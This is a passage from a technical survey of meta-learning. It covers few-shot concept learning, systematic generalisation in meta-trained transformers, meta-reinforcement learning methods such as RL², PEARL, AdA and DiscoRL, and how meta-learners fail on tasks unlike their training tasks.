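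The choice of features explained 99.4% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, and the choice of learning rule explained 0.1%. This is further evidence that what a learner starts with matters more than how it updates. But the seven rules were all simple and fairly similar, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a very different rule could do. None of the models closed the gap with people over the first few images, which is the part that matters most for few-shot learning. In a second experiment, people saw only one image of each object before the test. The best models again did worse than people when the new images were blurred, noisy, resized or had pixels missing.

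### Characters as programs for drawing

After seeing one example of a new character, people can recognise it, copy it, draw variations on it and pick out its parts. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a model that can do the same. The method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for drawing it, which specifies the pen strokes and how they join.

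Given one drawing, the model searches for simple programs that explain it well. To classify a new drawing, the model scores how well the same program explains that one too. Another person's version of a character may differ at almost every pixel and still come from the same strokes. The model matched people at one-shot classification and did better than the deep learning methods of the time. Many of the characters it drew were indistinguishable from ones that people drew.

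It differs from the neural methods in that researchers built in its prior, the idea that characters consist of strokes, much as EMPA's designers built in the idea that games consist of objects. A prototypical network has to learn useful features from its training data, but the same method also works on photographs, which aren't made of strokes.

Neural networks' high scores on Omniglot also come from an easier test than the original. Lake and colleagues asked learners to choose among 20 characters from the same alphabet, which tend to look alike. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out that most later papers mix characters from different alphabets. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, found clear improvement in one-shot classification, partly on these easier versions. It found less improvement on the other four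 tasks they had set, and no approach that came close to people's ability to do all of them with the same concept.

### Learning to combine new words

Someone who learns the verb "skip" can immediately understand "skip twice" and "skip backwards". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing about a neural network guarantees this ability, which they called systematicity. For example, a network might understand "John saw Mary" but not "Mary saw John".

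Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train the ability through meta-learning. They taught 25 people an invented language whose phrases stand for sequences of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The word "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red, and "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. The word "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. People saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then had to interpret ten new phrases, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

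The network, a small transformer with 1.4 million weights, received the 14 examples and a new phrase as input. It had trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The network matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in its training with the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the rate people make them. A better measure of the network's ability is its accuracy when it always gives its most probable answer. In the best of ten training runs, it got every phrase right this way.

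The network needed no more examples of the new language than people did, but it saw far more examples in total, because it trained on 100,000 episodes containing 2.4 million phrases and went through them 50 times. The people had no practice on invented languages, though they had a lifetime of using real ones. Lake and Baroni do not think children learn from thousands of artificial grammars, but they suggest that practice could also make children better at learning and combining words. This would fit Frank's finding that children's word learning speeds up with age.

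The same approach worked on two established tests of language processing. In one, the network had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations after seeing it once by itself. An ordinary transformer got 99% of these wrong, while the meta-trained one got 0.2% wrong. But when the tests required longer outputs or new sentence structures, the meta-trained network failed every time.

### Whether the network learned rules

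Three later studies argue that the network learned something narrower than the ability to combine words. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network had the same combination of rules as a training language and differed only in their words and colours. The network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar pattern and filling in the new words. In one of the 200 languages, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times" and got only 41% of the phrases right.

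Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network on 100 random phrases in the kind of language that people had learned. They ran each phrase with every assignment of words to colours, which should make no difference. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 25 wrong under every assignment, and 24 right under only some. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the key colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

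The network could also learn a word that repeats a colour two to eight times, the range used in training, but not one that repeats it once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any words for "four times", it could not reliably learn one later, even though its training had included words for "three times" and "five times".

They add that the method is a kind of pretraining, because the network's weights don't change when it is given a new language. It still fits the definition of meta-learning used here, since training reduces the network's errors on a new task after it is given that task's examples. But because its weights stay fixed, the network can never learn a word or colour outside its fixed vocabulary, whereas a MAML network can add new symbols and train on them.

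Lake and Baroni had written that the method would not handle tasks unlike those in training, which explains the failure at nine repetitions. A failure reported in November 2026 is harder to explain this way. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and confirmed that it scored 95.2% on the original test. They then gave it examples of two rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps them in order. Both kinds of rule were familiar from training, and the phrases were no longer than those in training.

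The network was always right when a phrase used the reversing rule three times, but never when the order-keeping rule came between two uses of the reversing rule. It usually answered these phrases as if all three rules were the reversing one. Yet when the researchers split one of these phrases into two questions, the network answered both parts correctly 98.8% of the time.

A learner that had worked out the two rules should not fail in this way, so the failure is strong evidence that the network relies on combinations it has practised. Nobody has tested people on these phrases, so it is not known whether the network is less systematic than people.

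*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method beyond language to puzzles in which shapes move and change on a grid. There too, the network seems to depend on practice with combinations. Willkomm and colleagues report that accuracy on three-step puzzles fell from 87% to 21% when training no longer included demonstrations of two steps together.

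## Meta-reinforcement learning: agents that adapt within a few attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it explores a new one efficiently and then uses what it finds. Unlike a few-shot classifier, which is given its examples, the agent has to collect them by acting, so what it can learn depends on what it tries.

How much an agent should explore depends on which attempts count toward its score. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to score an agent on a new task. If the score is the total reward over the first k attempts, any reward the agent gives up to explore lowers its score. If only the attempt after those k counts, the agent can explore during the first k without lowering its score.

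### A bandit with one good arm

A bandit task is a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown chances of paying out. One pull of an arm is one sample. Suppose there are two arms. One pays a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It pulls the left arm and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the left arm is the good one rises from 50% to 90%:

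(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A loss on the left arm would have lowered the probability that it is the better arm to 10%. Because the arms are opposites, a loss on the right arm is as good evidence for the left arm as a win on the left. Each result in favour of the left arm multiplies its odds by nine, and each one against it divides them by nine. Two wins in a row on the left raise the probability to 98.8%, while a win followed by a loss returns it to 50%.

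A learner that always pulls the arm more likely to be the good one has an expected reward of 0.5 on its first pull and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on its second. Over 100 pulls, its expected total is about 89.4, compared with 90 if it had known the good arm from the start.

### When exploring is worth the cost

In that task, both arms are equally informative, so the learner loses nothing by pulling the one that looks better. Suppose instead that the learner knows the left arm gives a reward 60% of the time. The right arm gives a reward 90% of the time in half of all tasks and 10% of the time in the other half, so its average is 50%. A learner that considers only the next reward will never try the right arm.

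With ten pulls, it is worth trying the right arm once. Half the time it pays, which raises the chance that it will pay again to 82%, and the learner stays with it. Otherwise the learner switches to the left arm. This plan earns 0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 6.89 on average, compared with 6 from pulling only the left arm. With just one pull, the learner should choose the left arm, because its expected payout is 0.6 and the right arm's is 0.5.

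The policy that makes this trade-off perfectly is called the Bayes-adaptive optimum. It treats the learner's belief about the task as part of its situation. For a bandit with n pulls left, the value of holding belief b is:

V(b, n) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + E V(b′, n − 1) ]

Here r(b, a) is the expected reward from arm a, b′ is the belief after seeing the result, and E is the average over possible results. An exploratory pull can be the best choice even if it lowers the first term, because a more accurate belief raises the second.

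In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trace this idea to control theory from 1960 and note that the exact calculation is usually impractical. The belief is a single number in the first bandit, but in a task with ten situations and five actions it has to cover 500 transition probabilities and 50 average rewards. The calculation also has to consider how every possible result would change that belief.

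### Training a fast learner with a slow one

In November 2016, two groups published much the same way to approximate the optimum without calculating it. Duan and colleagues called their version RL², because it uses reinforcement learning to produce a reinforcement learning procedure. The other version comes from DeepMind's Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. RL² repeats these steps:

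1. The training program draws a task at random and clears the network's memory, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and whether the episode has just ended.
3. The network updates its memory and chooses an action. It keeps the memory when an episode ends, because the next episode is another attempt at the same task.
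4. After a fixed number of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all of them.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and only its memory changes on a new task. MAML adapts an agent by updating its weights after a batch of attempts, whereas a network with memory can adapt after every step.

The bandit whose arms give rewards on 90% and 10% of pulls shows why this produces a learner. The good arm is on the left in half the training tasks and on the right in the other half, so a fixed preference for either arm earns only 0.5 a pull on average. The network can do better only if earlier rewards influence its later choices. Here its memory needs to hold only one number, the count of results in favour of the left arm minus the count against it. When Wang and colleagues stopped giving their network the rewards as input,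 it did no better than chance.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the slow training succeeds completely, the network behaves like the Bayes-adaptive optimum. Duan and colleagues tested how close a trained network comes to this optimum on bandits whose arms each had a random payout rate between 0 and 1. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits. Thompson sampling draws a guess of each arm's payout rate from the current belief and pulls the arm with the highest guess. The Gittins index is the optimal method for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

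| Bandit | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did as well as the Gittins index on the smaller bandits but fell behind on the largest. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, it did as well as the index there too. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but the slow reinforcement learning had not found it.

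Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each, or two million pulls in total. On new bandits it did better than Thompson sampling, though not as well as the Gittins index. They also used bandits in which the two payout rates always add up to 100%, such as 90% and 10%. Standard algorithms ignore this link because they estimate each arm separately, but a network can learn it from the training tasks.

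The method also works from images. Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in small first-person mazes, with two attempts at each maze. In new mazes, it took an average of 52 steps to reach the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights. The settings allowed up to 250 million steps of training for the agent to learn to improve between attempts.

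### Inferring the task explicitly

RL² does not produce an explicit estimate of which task it faces. Two later methods, PEARL and VariBAD, add an encoder, a network that turns recent experience into a probability distribution over a short code for the task. In the two-armed bandit, the code would only have to identify the good arm.

PEARL, which Rakelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a form of Thompson sampling. It draws one code at random from this distribution, acts for a whole episode as if that code were correct, and then updates the distribution. After one win on the left arm, such an agent would have a 90% chance of acting as if the left arm were the good one and a 10% chance of acting as if the right arm were. Its expected reward on the next pull is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, less than the 0.82 it would get by always choosing the left arm. Random draws make it try every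 plausible option eventually, but it does not plan which test would be most informative.

PEARL can train on stored steps from earlier policies, as Q-learning does. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) credits PEARL with significantly improving sample efficiency during meta-training.

VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues, trains its encoder to predict observations and rewards. It gives the policy the encoder's full distribution over possible tasks, including its uncertainty, instead of a single estimate. The policy can therefore learn to explore while the task is uncertain and stop once it is clear, which brings it closer to the Bayes-adaptive optimum.

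Both methods represent the task with a Gaussian distribution, a single bell-shaped curve in each dimension. In *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that PEARL's fixed Gaussian prior blurs the boundaries between distinct kinds of task, such as running forwards and jumping. They also describe a circular problem early in training. The encoder needs informative experience to identify the task, but the policy cannot collect that experience until it can do something sensible.

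### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bandit tasks and small mazes vary in only a few ways. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind applied memory-based meta-reinforcement learning to a far wider range of tasks. Its Adaptive Agent, AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person.

Each XLand task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to experiment. If it combines the wrong pair, it may destroy an object it needs and have to wait for the next attempt. The agent receives a reward only while the goal is satisfied.

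XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers made a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. At any given moment, most of these tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the researchers automated the selection. The system estimates how far the agent's score on each task falls short of what it could achieve, trains the agent on the tasks with the largest estimated shortfall, and replaces them as the agent improves. The selected tasks became more complex over time, although the researchers had not programmed this. Agents trained on these tasks adapted much better than agents trained on random ones.

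AdA's network has 353 million weights and uses a transformer as its memory. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It trained for 100 billion steps, and a smaller agent guided its actions for the first four billion. At 7.5 steps a second, that is about 420 years of continuous play, roughly 40 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake.

AdA was then tested on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, with its weights fixed. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of them. AdA and trained human players also played 30 hand-designed tasks. The median score of both rose over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply as people did, especially early on. Thirteen attempts, the most that AdA had in these tests, take less than nine minutes.

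In one of the hand-made tasks, AdA first tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked or reached a dead end. On later attempts, it went straight to the right objects and combined them more efficiently. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version whose weights had been trained further on the hand-made tasks.

The comparison with people is good evidence about the speed of adaptation but weak evidence about who is better at the tasks. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed some tasks that people solved, including one that involved pushing one object with another, which XLand's tasks very rarely require. People failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because the controls were difficult.

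The agents' performance depended on several parts of the design. An agent with the plain recurrent memory used in RL² did not adapt well in XLand, while one that could look back at specific earlier moments did. A larger task pool led to better scores than one with 200 million tasks, particularly for larger networks. Without a smaller agent to guide it at first, a large network learned less than a small one. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13, but those trained with up to 24 and given a longer memory continued to adapt for more than 30 minutes.

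AdA could also learn from a demonstration, although its training had not included any. When an expert agent controlled its body for the first attempt, AdA did better on the remaining attempts than it did without help, but it still did not match the expert.

### Learning from recorded learning histories

RL² and AdA train by acting, but a transformer can also pick up a learning procedure from recordings of other agents as they learn. Laskin and colleagues introduced this method, called algorithm distillation, in 2022.

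The researchers first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save every episode, from the first attempts to the last. They then train a transformer to predict each action from the preceding steps, across several episodes. Later actions are better than earlier ones, so accurate prediction requires the transformer to model the improvement as well as the behaviour. On a new task, the transformer acts, receives its own growing history as input, and continues the pattern of improvement without any change to its weights.

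The transformer can learn in fewer episodes than the algorithm it imitates. If the original agent needed 1,000 episodes to learn a task, researchers can keep only every tenth recorded episode, so the transformer trains on a history in which the agent improves ten times as fast.

Decision-pretrained transformers, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023, are instead trained to predict the best action in a task from the current situation and a set of recorded steps from that task. The recordings can come from a poor or random policy, but the method requires knowing the best action for every training task.

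In the two-armed bandit, suppose the recording contains a single win on the left arm. "Left" is the correct answer in 90% of the training tasks that produced such a recording. Like the network trained on coins from one mint, the transformer learns to match this frequency and gives "left" a probability of 90%. If it then samples its action from these probabilities, it performs Thompson sampling.

Both methods avoid training a large network by trial and error, which is slow and unstable. However, Grigsby and colleagues point out that meta-learning is harder from a fixed dataset. An agent's own choices can lead it to situations that the dataset doesn't cover, and it cannot collect more data about them during training.

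### Discovering the learning rule itself

The agents described so far adapt to a new task through their memory or their input. Other research looks for better rules for updating an agent's weights. People designed the rules for Q-learning and policy gradients, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) set out to find such rules automatically. In 2025, DeepMind published a much larger search in *Nature*.

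The result is DiscoRL, described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Q-learning uses a formula to set the target for each update, whereas DiscoRL uses a neural network, called the meta-network, which receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs the targets. Some of the agent's predictions have no meaning at first, so the search can discover what is worth predicting.

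Meta-training uses a large population of agents, each playing its own game. The agents update their weights to bring their outputs closer to targets from the meta-network, which are random at first. The system then computes how a small change to the meta-network would have changed the agents' updates, and so their later rewards, and adjusts the meta-network to increase those rewards. After meta-training, the meta-network stays fixed and new agents use it to learn from scratch.

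Disco57, a version discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked on two sets of games that it had not trained on, despite their very different images and controls. DeepMind added those games to the training set to produce Disco103 and tested both versions on three further environments. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed many existing algorithms and improved as the training games became more numerous and varied. Some of the predictions it invented anticipated large rewards. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) says that Disco103 can match or surpass human-designed policy-gradient methods across Atari and two other benchmarks.

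The search took a lot of computation. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of its 57 games, or 34 billion in total. If the rule saved each new agent 100 million steps, it would have to train more than 340 agents to save as many steps as the search used. DiscoRL also does not adapt within a few attempts, because every new agent starts with random weights and still needs millions of steps.

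Gaspard ran a small independent test of Disco103 and trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives average scores after four million steps, with five agents per game and method. Higher scores are better.

| Game | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
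| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN beat Disco103 in four of the six games. Disco103 was discovered using larger networks that learned from images for 20 to 200 million steps, whereas the agents in this test were small and received the contents of the Atari console's memory instead of the screen. These conditions put Disco103 at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when agents are small and training is short. GREMLIN did better than its own untrained starting point in all 26 games tested, including these six, so even artificial games can improve a learning rule. It used 225 million steps, less than 1% of Disco57's total.

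### A memory that trains during the task

RL² keeps overwriting its memory, so an early clue can be lost. A transformer keeps the earlier steps, but the cost of looking back over all of them grows with the square of their number. Najar and colleagues offer an alternative in METTA, where the memory is itself a small neural network that continues to train while the agent acts. After every step, its weights M change:

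M ← M − η ∇ℓ(M)

The loss ℓ measures how well the memory network predicts one encoding of the latest step from another, so the network can learn even without reward. η is the step size. The outer loop learns the encodings and the memory network's starting weights so that this update stores information that helps the policy. At the end of each episode, the agent saves a short summary that it can look up in later episodes.

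The researchers tested METTA on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded more than 50% of the time on kinds of task absent from training, such as a new way of handling an object. In some tests, its success rate was about 40 percentage points higher than the other methods' rates.

Turning off the memory's training made little difference on a set of ten kinds of task in which the agent could see the goal and only had to recognise which kind it was. But when the robot had to push an object to a hidden goal, the full agent did much better on its first attempt. Without the memory's training, the agent improved over repeated attempts but was still behind after 25.

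The updates also made a large difference in mazes with a reward only at the target. After 1.5 million training steps, METTA needed an average of 195 steps per episode, compared with 373 and 427 for two transformer-based agents. It visited 45% of the maze, compared with 33% and 25% for the other two. One of them covered exactly the same ground in each episode, so it had not learned from its failed searches to look elsewhere.

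### Using the same knowledge in different robot bodies

An agent that has learned to adapt in one robot body usually has to start again in another, because its knowledge of tasks is mixed up with its knowledge of how to move. Meng and colleagues' method, ReMAP, separates the two.

The researchers first train the part that identifies the task, using a simplified agent that has a position and a speed but no legs or joints. This part learns to recognise the type of task and how far or how fast to go. Its prior is more flexible than PEARL's because it can add a new category when the existing ones don't fit. Each robot then separately learns to follow simple movement commands, without having to identify the task. Finally, the researchers connect the task-identifying part to each robot's movement controller and train a small component to estimate how long each command should last, since some bodies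 take longer than others to respond.

Across four simulated bodies, ReMAP needed 38 million interactions to perform about as well as its strongest competitor did with 160 million. It needed fewer because it learns about the tasks only once, on an agent that is easy to control. Even so, it averaged 9.5 million interactions per body, so adapting to a new body still takes far more than a few attempts.

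### Where the training tasks come from

All these methods need a large supply of training tasks, and each task needs a reward. Grigsby and colleagues note that most research uses toy problems because similar tasks are easy to generate. They describe AdA as a rare exception, for which a team of developers adapted a commercial game engine. Language models and fast simulators are making new environments easier to produce, but writing rewards for everything an agent might later have to do remains hard.

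Their method, MetaBFM, combines meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model, an agent that practises without any task reward and learns policies for many possible goals. Such a model describes each situation s by a list of features φ(s), and approximates any reward as a weighted sum of them:

reward ≈ φ(s) · z

On a new task, the agent estimates the weights z from the rewards it has seen and follows the policy it already learned for those weights. In a test on a grid of coloured squares, this worked for unfamiliar rewards as long as the layout stayed the same, but failed when training included several layouts. An agent based on RL² could handle changes in both rewards and layout, but only after training on many of each.

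MetaBFM adds a network that infers the current layout from recent steps, along with a bonus for visiting new situations within each series of attempts. It performed about as well as ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on tasks like those in training and could also adapt to rewards unlike any it had trained on.

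## What happens outside the tasks a meta-learner was trained on

A meta-learner needs few samples because its training has already ruled out most possible tasks. If a new task is one of those, the same assumptions make it harder to learn.

### New settings and new kinds of task

The task distribution is the range of tasks that training draws from and how often each one comes up. Hoppmann and Scholz define a reinforcement learning task by its possible situations and actions, its rewards, the effects of each action, its starting situations and its length. Tasks in one distribution usually have the same form of input and the same length, but the rest can vary.

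A robot that has practised opening doors faces a variation of a familiar task when a door is in a new position, but a new kind of task when it has to pull a lever instead. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, argue that most research on meta-reinforcement learning had tested only variations of familiar tasks. They count a change in a simulated runner's friction, or a reward for running backwards instead of forwards, as a variation of one task.

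Settings can also fall outside the range used in training. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to reach a hidden goal while a wind pushed them in a random direction. Training included every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quarter of the area. Their method, MetaBFM, can estimate an unfamiliar reward from the results it gets, and it did much better than an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent when the goal was in that quarter. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although its training had allowed only three per task.

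### A learner that becomes sure of the wrong arm

A learner can be perfect for its training tasks and fail on others. An example is the best learner for the bandit where one arm pays out on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%. It counts the results in favour of each arm and plays the arm that is ahead. If the count is tied, it stays with the arm it just played.

Suppose this learner faces two arms, which give a reward 80% and 60% of the time, and picks its first arm at random. Let x be the evidence for the better arm minus the evidence against it, starting at 0. While the learner plays the 80% arm, x rises by 1 with probability 0.8 and falls by 1 with probability 0.2. A reward from the 60% arm counts as evidence against the other arm, so while the learner plays the 60% arm, x falls by 1 with probability 0.6 and rises by 1 with probability 0.4. The learner switches to the worse arm when x reaches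 −1 and to the better arm when x reaches +1.

The count is a random walk that tends to drift in favour of whichever arm the learner is playing. If each step goes with the drift with probability p, the chance that the walk ever gets k steps back against it is

((1 − p) / p)^k

The chance that the count ever moves k steps against the drift is (1/4)^k on the 80% arm and (2/3)^k on the 60% arm. Just after switching to an arm, the learner will leave it only if the count moves two steps against the drift, so it has a 1/16 chance of ever leaving the better arm and a 4/9 chance of ever leaving the worse one.

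Let B be the chance that a learner that has just switched to the worse arm ends up on it for good. It either stays from now on, with probability 5/9, or leaves and later comes back to the same position:

B = 5/9 + (4/9 × 1/16) × B, so B = 4/7

A learner that starts on the better arm has a 1/4 chance of ever switching, so it ends up on the worse arm with probability 1/4 × 4/7 = 1/7. A learner that starts on the worse arm has a 1/3 chance of never leaving it. If it does leave, it has a 1/16 × 4/7 = 1/28 chance of ending up back there, so it ends up on the worse arm with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/28 = 5/14. Averaged over the two starting arms, the probability of ending up on the worse arm is 1/4.

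So in one run out of four, the learner settles on the worse arm forever. This never happens in its training tasks, where the worse arm loses nine times out of ten and the learner soon abandons it. On the new bandit, the learner's long-run average reward is 0.75 per pull, halfway between the averages for always playing the better arm and for choosing an arm by coin toss.

More experience makes the mistake worse. A hundred pulls of the 60% arm typically bring 60 wins and 40 losses, which puts the learner's odds that it has the good arm at 9²⁰ to 1, or about ten billion billion to one. An arm that paid 90% of the time would produce exactly that record about once in 400 trillion runs, but the learner's prior allows only payout rates of 90% and 10%. A learner that allowed for any payout rate, such as Thompson sampling with a broad prior, would keep trying the other arm occasionally and would eventually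 find the better one.

### Memorising the training tasks

A meta-learner can also fail on new tasks because it never learned to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that has to judge how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object is a separate task, and the support set shows the object at several known angles. With only 50 objects in training, the network can memorise the standard position of each one, recognise the object in the query picture and ignore the support set. It then does well even on new pictures of those 50 objects. For a new object, it can only work out the standard position from the support set, which it has not learned to use.

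A meta-learner can memorize a label for each training character instead of learning to use the examples it is given, and it then does poorly on new characters. Few-shot image tests usually prevent this by shuffling the labels between episodes. Yin and colleagues instead gave each character a permanent label. On Omniglot, with 20 characters and one example of each, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8%, compared with 5% for random guessing and about 96% for MAML with shuffled labels.

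Shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the support set is the patient's record of responses to earlier drugs. A designer cannot assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the system may memorise what worked for the patients in its training data and learn to ignore medical histories, which it would need for a new patient.

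Their remedy limits how much the network can memorise. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss on the query set + β × D( q(θ) ‖ N(0, 1) )

Here θ stands for the weights that stay fixed during adaptation. Training treats each one as a bell-shaped distribution, q(θ), and D measures how far that distribution is from a standard one that contains no information about the tasks. Storing 50 standard positions takes more information than storing a general method for reading the position off the support set, so the penalty favours the method. The setting β controls the penalty's strength. If it is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the weights hold too little information to do the task.

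| Test on new classes or objects | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot, permanent labels | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot, permanent labels | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| MiniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot, permanent labels | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Object angles (squared error, lower is better) | 5.39 | 2.26 |

A standard penalty on large weights helped another meta-learning method much less. Memorisation is also hard to spot during training, because the networks that memorised the objects had lower training error than the ones that learned to adapt.

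Something similar may happen in reinforcement learning. Mandi and colleagues trained PEARL, the method that infers a code for the task from recent experience, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called RLBench. On an eleventh task, it did not improve as it gathered experience. They suggest that the training tasks looked so different from one another that a single image was enough to identify each one, so the agent never had to learn to use its experience.

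### New positions and new skills in Meta-World

Meta-World, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks used to test METTA, has separate tests for new settings and new kinds of task. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced its 50 kinds of task, such as closing a drawer or inserting a peg. In ML1, the robot practises one kind of task and then has to do it with the object or goal in new positions. In ML10 and ML45, it practises 10 or 45 kinds and then has to learn five others.

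McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, ran MAML and RL² on both harder tests and gave each agent ten episodes to adapt. Both had only modest success on the new kinds of task, although meta-reinforcement learning methods have less trouble with ML1. MAML did about equally well whether it was trained on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports MAML's results by task. In training, the robot learned to open a door with an 80% success rate. On new tasks, it closed a door 42% of the time and, helped by its practice at sweeping, swept an object into a hole 20% of the time. It never succeeded at pulling a lever or placing an object on a shelf. Its success on the new tasks rose early in training, then fell as it specialised in the training tasks.

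*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports better results with a method that learns from demonstrations instead of rewards. The method combines meta-training with fine-tuning on a few examples of the new task.

| Method and test | Success on practised kinds of task | Success on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, ML10 | 21% | 13% |
| Meta-imitation with fine-tuning, ML10 | 87% | 57% |
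| Meta-imitation with fine-tuning, ML45 | 79% | 38% |

The two tests hold out different tasks, so the lower score on ML45 does not mean that training on more kinds of task hurts performance. On 25 tasks from RLBench, the same method succeeded only 11% of the time.

METTA's success rate of over 50% on new kinds of task can't be compared with McLean and colleagues' results, because Najar and colleagues gave the agent the goal's location, while McLean and colleagues hid it. Scores in Meta-World also depend heavily on the reward function. McLean and colleagues found that the benchmark's designers had replaced its rewards without clearly documenting the change, and that many papers had compared scores from the two versions. One method for learning ten tasks at once succeeded 61% of the time with the old rewards and 83% with the new ones.

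Grigsby and colleagues' results from November 2026 show the gap most clearly. MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 tasks and matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 kinds of task it had practised in ML45, but it failed on the five new kinds. They then had it bring the gripper to a hidden point, an unfamiliar goal that needed only familiar movements. It gradually learned to, so an unfamiliar goal was less of an obstacle than an unfamiliar skill.

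### An abstract rule or its statistical traces

Whether a new task is familiar also depends on what the learner learned in training. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tested whether meta-trained agents learn the rule behind a set of tasks or only the statistical patterns that the rule produces.

In their game, a board of 7 by 7 tiles starts out white except for one red tile. Clicking a white tile reveals it as red or blue, and the player tries to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each set of boards followed one of eight rules. Under one rule the red tiles always formed a rectangle, and under others they formed a symmetrical pattern or a pyramid.

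For each rule, the researchers also made control boards with similar statistics but no rule. To make them, they trained a network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48, which it usually did with at least 95% accuracy. They then started from a random board and made 20 passes over it, redrawing each tile in turn according to the network's prediction. The resulting boards had about as many red tiles and matching neighbours as the originals, but usually broke the rule.

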